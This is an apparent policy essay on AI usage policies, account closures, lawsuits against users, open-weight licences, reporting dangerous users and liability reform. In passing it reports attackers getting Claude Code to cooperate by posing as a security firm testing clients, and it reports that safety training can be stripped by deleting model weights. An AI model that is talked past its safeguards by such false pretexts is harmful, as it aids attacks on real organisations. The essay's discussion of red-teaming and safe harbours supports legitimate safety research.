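Usage policies may do more good by guiding engineers than by binding users. Developers often use them as a list of requests that the model should refuse. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed some prohibited material from the training data and trained the model to decline certain requests. These measures can stop a user who has never seen the policy, but they don't require a contract, because a company can take them without anyone's agreement.

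The training also does not enforce every rule. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice that their developers' terms restricted. Klyman adds that developers have less reason to build filters to enforce bans that few other companies share.

### Closing accounts

A provider that runs the model on its own computers can watch for violations and cut off the user. It hardly needs a usage policy to do so, since a company can generally refuse to serve someone. The policy mainly protects the provider from complaints that it closed a paying customer's account without good reason. It also gives staff a common standard.

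OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies, including some that ran scams or covert influence campaigns. In the first half of 2025 it also sent 75,027 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. This is a large increase in detection and reporting but not necessarily in prevention, because ChatGPT had gained many users in the meantime and OpenAI had improved its detection.

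In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign, closed the accounts over about ten days and warned the victims. Closing the accounts probably limited the damage, but by then the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets.

The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of success. A provider could close a million accounts in a year and prevent very little if most belonged to spammers who opened new ones the next day. More useful measures would be how many dangerous users came back, how many moved to another service and how many innocent people lost their accounts.

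When Klyman looked, developers had published very little about how they enforced their usage rules. Of 14 that answered questions for a set of transparency reports, ten disclosed some general information about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons for their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. It is reasonable for developers to keep the details of detection secret, because criminals would use them, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of successful appeals.

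### Customers with something to lose

The threat of suspension works better on companies. In the earlier hold-up example, losing access to Heron's model would cost Carewell $80,000. Carewell is also easy to identify and locate, and it probably has a lawyer. Klyman expects companies to follow usage policies for these reasons, even when the developer rarely checks.

Several policies can apply to the same firm, however. Amazon's cloud service sold models from seven developers in Klyman's sample, including Amazon itself. Klyman compared policies on the 127 prohibitions, counting a match when both policies included a prohibition or both omitted it. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on less than 60% of them. A cloud company could apply the strictest version of every rule to all its customers, but that would block uses that most of the developers allow. Klyman found little evidence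 that cloud companies were enforcing each developer's rules separately.

California's AI Transparency Act tries to strengthen this kind of control. It requires large providers to build hidden labels into AI-generated images, video and audio, and to make firms that license their systems keep the labelling. A provider that learns a firm has disabled the labelling must cancel the firm's licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much, because the provider may be unable to enforce its contract. But the Act also directly orders the firm to stop using the system once its licence is cancelled, so it relies less on contract law than their criticism suggests.

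### Can a provider sue the user?

As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its rules on responsible use. For example, the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, had terms that would rule out fake intimate images of real people. Many people made such images anyway, and the developer sued none of them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue websites that offered the images to the public.

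Henderson and Lemley give several legal reasons to doubt that a developer would win:

- **Copyright.** A software company can usually sue a customer who breaks its licence for copyright infringement, because the customer needs permission to copy the code. But a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, come from an automated process, and so does its output. Copyright may protect neither, which would leave the developer with nothing to license.
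- **Contract.** Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create a similar right by another route. Courts disagree about when this defeats a contract. A ban on using answers to train a rival model is the most vulnerable, because it restricts copying. A ban on impersonating people has a better chance, because it concerns what someone does with the copy.
- **Hacking law.** The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person who is allowed to use a computer system doesn't commit hacking just by using it for a forbidden purpose.
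- **Damages.** A provider would struggle to put a figure on its own loss. If a user makes a fake nude picture of his neighbour, most of the harm falls on her.

AI companies may also be reluctant to win such cases. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms prohibited that use, so a ruling that made website terms easier to enforce could hurt them more than it helped.

At least one provider has sued since then. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man in Texas, alleging that he broke its terms by using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI wants damages and a permanent court order against him, and describes the case as apparently the first of its kind. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) calls it one of the first. Microsoft had already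 sued people in December 2024 for allegedly using stolen customer credentials to make harmful images with its AI service, but that case relied mainly on hacking and other statutes.

The xAI case will do little to stop this man, whom police had arrested five months earlier on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It might deter others, but people who aren't deterred by a long prison sentence are unlikely to worry about damages for breach of contract.

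The lawsuit against the user may be more useful to xAI as support for its position that users are to blame for what Grok produces. The company alleges that the man wrote prompts to get around Grok's safeguards, but even if it won on every claim, that wouldn't show the safeguards were adequate. A claim in London's High Court tests whether xAI itself is responsible for what users make. In November two US state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, and Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that the attorneys general blame a feature of the product.

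Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. A statute applies to everyone, whether or not they accepted any terms, and voters can influence it. It also doesn't depend on a company's willingness to sue, and a company may be more eager to enforce its ban on competitors than its ban on hate speech. Congress has since done this for fake intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish them without the person's consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

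Private rules would still have some advantages. A provider can change them quickly, and it can forbid hateful or misleading content that the First Amendment prevents American legislators from banning. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge this, and they would accept enforcing some narrow rules against harmful use. But a provider can usually get these advantages by refusing requests and closing accounts, without going to court.

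### Models that anyone can copy

Refusals and closed accounts are far less effective when a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see what they do. Users can also remove its safety training, and Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3% of a model's weights was enough to do this.

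Suppose a company called Heron publishes a model under a licence that forbids fraud. Boris accepts the licence, removes the model's refusals and uploads the result under a new name, without the licence. A scammer then downloads Boris's copy. Heron may be able to sue Boris if it can find him, but the scammer never agreed to the licence.

People regularly upload copies of models with the licence changed or missing. Meta sent takedown notices in 2023 after its Llama model spread beyond the people the company had approved, but gave up as copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices.

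The open-weight developers in Klyman's sample averaged 24.5 prohibitions each, against 20 for the others. One likely reason is that many of them copied standard licences with long lists. Klyman also suggests that developers give up little by adding a ban they can't enforce. The comparison leaves out developers with no usage policy, many of which publish their weights. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no rules on use.

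Licence terms can still influence an honest company, which may not want to explain to its lawyers why it ignored them, but they do not make a dangerous model safe to publish. In 2024 Meta cited the usage policy for Llama 2 when a US government agency asked about the risks of open models. Henderson and Lemley reasonably warn policymakers not to treat such a policy as protection against misuse.

### When a provider finds a dangerous user

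On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and closed her account, but it did not contact the police before the attack.

OpenAI said afterwards that the conversations had not met its standard for telling the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It also discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had enforced its rule, but the ban neither kept her off ChatGPT nor alerted anyone who could have intervened.

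British Columbia makes the more serious allegation that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police but Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting. The province bases the allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

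Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its standard for reporting users, would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and would get better at catching banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new standard. Altman later apologised to the town. The province alleges in its suit that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

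By September, victims' families had filed seven lawsuits in federal court in northern California. That month, teachers and students who were at the school filed 30 more (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). They allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). British Columbia sued later that month, seeking money for the town's recovery and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

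OpenAI's terms don't promise outsiders that it will close an account or call the police, so these plaintiffs must persuade a court that it had a duty to act anyway. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is harder to make about someone whose account OpenAI had closed over conversations about violence, although finding a user alarming doesn't mean it knew she would attack a school.

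A court could ask what a reasonable provider would have looked for, so that providers don't benefit from never looking for danger. Deciding which users a provider should then report is harder. In the invented figures below, Heron's filter flags 10,000 users a year for talk of violence, and five of them will attack someone.

| Whom Heron reports | People reported | Future attackers among them |
|---|---|---|
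| Everyone the filter flags | 10,000 | 5 |
| Those whom a trained reviewer finds alarming | 200 | 4 |
| Those who seem about to attack | 10 | 1 |

Reporting everyone would send the police after 9,995 people who were never going to hurt anyone, including crime writers and frightened teenagers. Some people in a crisis would stop confiding in the chatbot, or might be harmed when armed officers arrived. The strictest standard spares nearly all of these people but misses four of the five attackers. On these numbers, the middle standard looks best to me. Providers have published too little for outsiders to work out the real figures, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI's old standard was reasonable at the time.

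US law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the national clearing house, regardless of its terms of service. No comparable federal law generally requires a provider to report a user who seems to be planning a shooting.

### The cost to safety research

Researchers who test whether a model will help with a crime often have to ask it to do so, which usually breaks the usage policy. They could lose their accounts or, in theory, be sued. In 2023 Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". Researchers who were investigating whether image generators reproduced copyrighted work complained that the clause discouraged their research, and Midjourney then removed it.

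Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 forbade users to bypass the model's safety measures and made no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley argue that such terms discourage honest researchers without stopping criminals. A university's lawyers may well block a project that breaks a contract, but criminals face no such review.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Under the technical one, companies would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting an independent body approve researchers or hear their appeals. Klyman reports that none of the seven major developers the group examined had a comprehensive exemption for research, and that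 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies to stop enforcing their policies disproportionately against such work.

Providers offer limited protection for safety research. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue security researchers to cover some research on model safety. Anthropic's usage policy allows people to try to bypass its safeguards if they first get the company's permission. This helps researchers Anthropic trusts, but it also lets the company choose who may look for its failures.

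Companies have a good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers got Claude to cooperate partly by pretending to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences. An independent body could make that trick harder by checking who applicants are and what they plan to test, and the company would no longer decide who is exempt. The promise not to sue is easier to give. Providers would lose almost nothing by it, because it would not protect impostors and providers hardly ever sue their users.

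## What could make the allocation fairer?

Promising not to sue safety researchers costs a provider almost nothing, but providers have little reason to give up clauses that save them money. Fairer terms will probably have to come from lawmakers, regulators or organised customers. The most promising remedy is a law that makes providers pay for the harms they can best prevent and stops them from using their terms to avoid paying. Better warnings are cheaper and easier to introduce, but they mainly help with mistakes that users can catch themselves.

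The table gives a rough assessment of five remedies against the four tests of a fair allocation.

| Remedy | Knowing agreement | Control of the risk | Ability to bear the loss | Protection for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings at the moment of use | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Voiding unfair terms | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Penalties for using void terms | No | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
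| Negotiated or approved terms | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Rarely |
| Liability set by statute, with insurance | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Failing the first test matters less when a law decides who pays, because the result doesn't then depend on the user's consent.

### Warnings at the moment of use

A permanent disclaimer in the chat, like the one DeepSeek promised Italy's consumer authority, costs a provider almost nothing, and Ana would see it while asking about Leo's medicine.

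But people easily stop noticing a warning that never disappears. If Ana asks 2,000 questions a year and 20 of them are about medicines, 99% of the warnings she sees come with questions about something else. A better warning would appear only with the dose and tell her what to do, for example, "This medicine comes in two strengths. Check which one is on your bottle."

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue against relying on disclosure in general. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies explain it well, and people read it, understand it and use it. If each of those five steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 17% of the time. Each new disclosure also competes with existing ones for people's attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep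 choosing disclosure because it looks cheap, meets little opposition and lets them avoid harder measures.

This is a strong argument against summaries of liability clauses but a weaker one against the warning about the bottle, which requires one simple action.

Disclosing a harsh clause can backfire. Newman and Sawicki cite a 2017 study by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan in which seeing an unenforceable term disclosed made people more likely to think it was enforceable. A prominent notice that Carewell pays no more than $100 might therefore discourage more valid claims than the same words in fine print. Newman and Sawicki also worry that companies will learn from strict consent rules how to make a harsh term binding, and that more of them will then use it.

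Consent works better when users can refuse and keep the service. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three advocacy groups, would require a company to ask adults separately, in plain words, before training its models on their chats. Accepting general terms would not count as consent, and the company could not charge more or offer a worse service to anyone who refused. Users can reasonably make that choice for themselves, but few could say what cap on the company's liability they would accept for an overdose.

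### Striking out unfair terms

Section 201 of the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would ban contract language that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for harm caused by an AI system. The ban would cover contracts between a developer and a deployer, such as Heron's contract with Carewell, and the terms that either company gives its users. Courts could not enforce a clause that broke these rules.

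The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so section 201 could help with losses that the EU's product liability rules leave out, such as a fine caused by bad tax advice. Its effect would vary by clause:

- **Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers** would probably be void, because they close off a forum or a procedure.
- **A $100 cap on an overdose claim** would be hard to defend as reasonable.
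- **A cap of one year's fees between Heron and Carewell** could go either way, and the companies might spend years arguing about it.
- **Indemnities** are the biggest gap. Section 201 doesn't mention them, so Carewell could argue that Ana still has to reimburse it for Leo's damages.

Newman and Sawicki want Congress to void user indemnities, partly for a political reason. In the 1990s, internet providers faced copyright liability themselves, so they had a reason to negotiate the compromise that became the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. If AI companies can pass their copyright risk to millions of scattered users, nobody with comparable influence will have a reason to seek a workable law.

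A fair objection to section 201 is that it treats a large bank like a three-person shop. The bank and Heron might both prefer private arbitration, but the bill would stop Heron from writing a clause that ruled out the courts. An exception for individually negotiated contracts would solve this.

In mid-2026 Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* still listed the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as its latest action. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Durbin is retiring. But Democrats, who take control of both houses that month, are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters.

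Several other proposals would limit what companies can put in their terms. The U.S. Senate text of Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, includes a section with the same heading as section 201. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void business-to-business contracts that shift a leading AI developer's liability onto others. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The SAFE CHAT Act* (2025) would void the whole contract for a minor's account, including any arbitration clause, even if the company didn't know the user's age. That rule would have prevented most of the argument in the Character.AI case over who should decide whether the children were bound.

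Illinois bill SB 3368 would stop companies from disclaiming liability for a chatbot's misleading information. A company would escape liability if it corrected the information and fully or substantially cured the harm within 30 days of learning about it. This exception suits Carewell's refund bot, because Carewell could refund all 400 customers and avoid a lawsuit, but it wouldn't suit a case where misleading information led to an overdose, because nobody could undo that harm.

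States have less power than Congress over arbitration clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode a California rule against many class-action waivers in consumer arbitration agreements. A state law that singled out AI companies' arbitration clauses would probably face the same objection, but Congress could create an exception by statute.

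### Making void terms costly

Voiding a clause doesn't help people who still think it is binding. California has refused since 1872 to enforce most noncompete clauses, which bar workers from joining a competitor, but Newman and Sawicki note that employers there kept using them.

In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara examined survey data on 11,500 American workers. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, even in states that don't enforce the clauses, and many cited the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer. The survey can't rule out that employers give noncompetes to people who would have stayed anyway, but the workers' explanations make this less likely. In Meirav Furth-Matzkin's experiments on leases, tenants who saw an unenforceable clause were also much more likely to accept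 costs that the law places on the landlord.

Newman and Sawicki propose penalties for companies that use void terms, such as fines or a presumption that the company is liable. They are most concerned about combinations of terms. A ban on class-action waivers would achieve little if a user still had to sue alone, in the provider's home court, for no more than $100.

The fine has to outweigh what the company saves. In the earlier example of the faulty tax agent, a €100 cap saved Heron €890,500 compared with a fair cap, even though a court struck it out for the users who sued. If a regulator catches one such clause in ten, the fine must exceed €8.9 million to remove the incentive. If it catches half of them, about €1.8 million is enough. Regular checks therefore allow much smaller fines, and an AI model can now search thousands of contracts for a particular clause at little cost.

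The AI LEAD Act would create some penalties of this kind. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue over a prohibited clause itself, and the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, although the bill doesn't set an amount.

The best objection to penalties is that companies can't always tell which terms are void. "Unreasonably limits liability" is a vague standard for a fine, and a cautious start-up might drop a fair cap on liability. Newman and Sawicki's focus on combinations of clauses adds to the uncertainty, because each clause might be acceptable alone. I would limit fines to clauses on a published list and clauses a company keeps after a regulator has told it to remove them.

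Agencies might also try to ban terms without waiting for Congress, which is quicker but less secure. The Federal Trade Commission banned most noncompetes in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect.

### Terms that the provider doesn't write alone

Regulators and consumer organisations can help write standard terms before anyone is hurt. Many American states made insurers match or exceed the cover in New York's 1943 standard fire policy, and state regulators still review many consumer insurance policies. In the Netherlands, consumer organisations negotiate standard terms with trade associations for whole industries.

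Collective negotiation is the best way to get something close to real agreement. Ana would not have to spend 48 minutes reading terms she can't change, because a specialist would read them for her and could refuse them. The specialist could also offer trades that no individual user can. For example, Heron might accept liability for injuries caused by dosing errors in exchange for keeping the right to ban new kinds of fraud overnight.

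The model terms that the AI Office may recommend under the AI Act are voluntary, and a provider whose contract already favours it has little reason to adopt them. Israel used to offer companies an incentive by letting them submit standard contracts to a tribunal for approval and protecting approved terms from later challenges. A law on AI terms could similarly presume that approved terms are fair and require providers to justify any departure from them.

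Approval can also protect a bad term. If a regulator overlooks a danger in one of the clauses in Heron's contract, users might be unable to challenge that clause for years. AI products also change much faster than fire insurance. Regulators could reduce both problems by approving only the clauses on liability, indemnities and disputes, limiting each approval to a year or two, and leaving the provider free to update its usage rules. Outsiders would still need separate protection, because a consumer organisation bargaining for Ana might accept a lower price in return for weaker promises to people like Leo.

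### Setting liability by statute

US law limits what a credit card holder owes for unauthorised use to $50, whatever the card agreement says. This assigns the main loss to the bank, which can monitor millions of transactions for fraud. The contract still covers matters such as interest, fees and how to report a stolen card.

There is some evidence that this kind of rule improves safety. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) compares card fraud in the United States and Britain. American banks generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could more easily insist that their systems were secure and blame the customer, yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to bank staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take customers'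 complaints seriously. The two countries differed in other ways, so this isn't proof, but an AI provider that can dismiss complaints by citing its terms has a similar reason to be careless.

The AI LEAD Act would also divide liability between companies. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. If Leo sued both companies and Carewell had done neither, the court would have to dismiss the claim against Carewell as long as Heron was in the case and could pay. If Heron was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, Carewell would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from Heron.

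This arrangement is good for Leo, who would usually have somebody to sue. It could give Carewell too little reason to test its app or hire a pharmacist, although a court might treat Carewell as the developer of the finished app.

Hawley has since proposed a different division for AI agents that hack other systems. AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Each party would be responsible for what it controls, but recklessness is hard to prove, and an outsider might get nothing if ordinary carelessness by the firm or user led an agent to shut down their business. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

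Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 could make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. A committee approved the bill in October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and a second committee was still considering it in mid-November.

The bill is based on the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text that has no clause voiding waivers and preserves any "defense available at law or in equity". A provider could argue that a waiver in its terms is such a defence. Courts would probably reject this argument for injuries from defective products, but a law that assigns liability should settle the question with one more sentence, stating that a contract can't move that liability back to the injured person.

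### Prices, access and insurance

The main objection to stricter liability is that users will pay for it through higher prices. The increase depends on whether the provider can fix the problem cheaply. In the earlier dosing example, a 2-cent check prevented the injuries, so someone who asks 20 dose questions a year would pay 40 cents more. If no fix existed, Heron would have to cover the expected loss of 50 cents per question, or $10 a year for the same user. George Priest argued in 1987 that insurance of this kind is poor value for people on low incomes, who pay the same higher price but receive less compensation for lost wages.

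Liability could also make a useful service disappear. Suppose that for every 100,000 dose questions, Heron's answers cause one injury and prevent three that would have happened if parents had guessed. If each injury costs $50,000, the answers save families a net $100,000, but Heron has to pay $50,000 for the injury it caused and earns nothing for the three it prevented. If Heron offers the service free and can't reduce the errors cheaply, it may stop answering dose questions, and two more children would be hurt for every 100,000 questions it refused.

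In the 1980s, lawsuits helped drive up the price of American vaccines, and several manufacturers left the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault compensation programme, which a small tax on vaccines now funds. A similar fund for AI could compensate people for serious injuries that a careful provider could not have prevented, while careless providers would remain liable in court. Each provider's contribution should rise with the number of injuries its products cause, so that providers still have an incentive to make them safe.

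Many Republicans also worry that new rules would help China overtake American AI companies. Liability for injuries in the United States would apply to Chinese providers too, and the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits. American companies would still bear the cost of liability, but their foreign rivals would find it harder to avoid the same cost in the American market.

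Insurance makes liability easier to bear, especially for small firms. If Carewell has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $500,000, its expected loss is $500 a year. Carewell might buy cover for $750 a year and avoid bankruptcy. The insurer would have a reason to ask for dosing tests before it sold the policy, and it could charge less if a pharmacist reviewed risky answers.

Many insurers, however, are currently trying to avoid AI risks. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that government policy could help create a strong AI insurance market, which would speed up adoption. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered specialist cover, through a company called Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This cover could protect Carewell if an update made Heron's model less accurate.

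Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one faulty model could produce claims from 10,000 firms in the same week. Car accidents, by contrast, mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many claims it will face. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to share the largest losses from terrorism so that insurers would keep offering cover, and it could do the same for AI. But providers might then take more risks at the taxpayer's expense, so the government should charge for this protection and require providers to pay a substantial part of any loss themselves.
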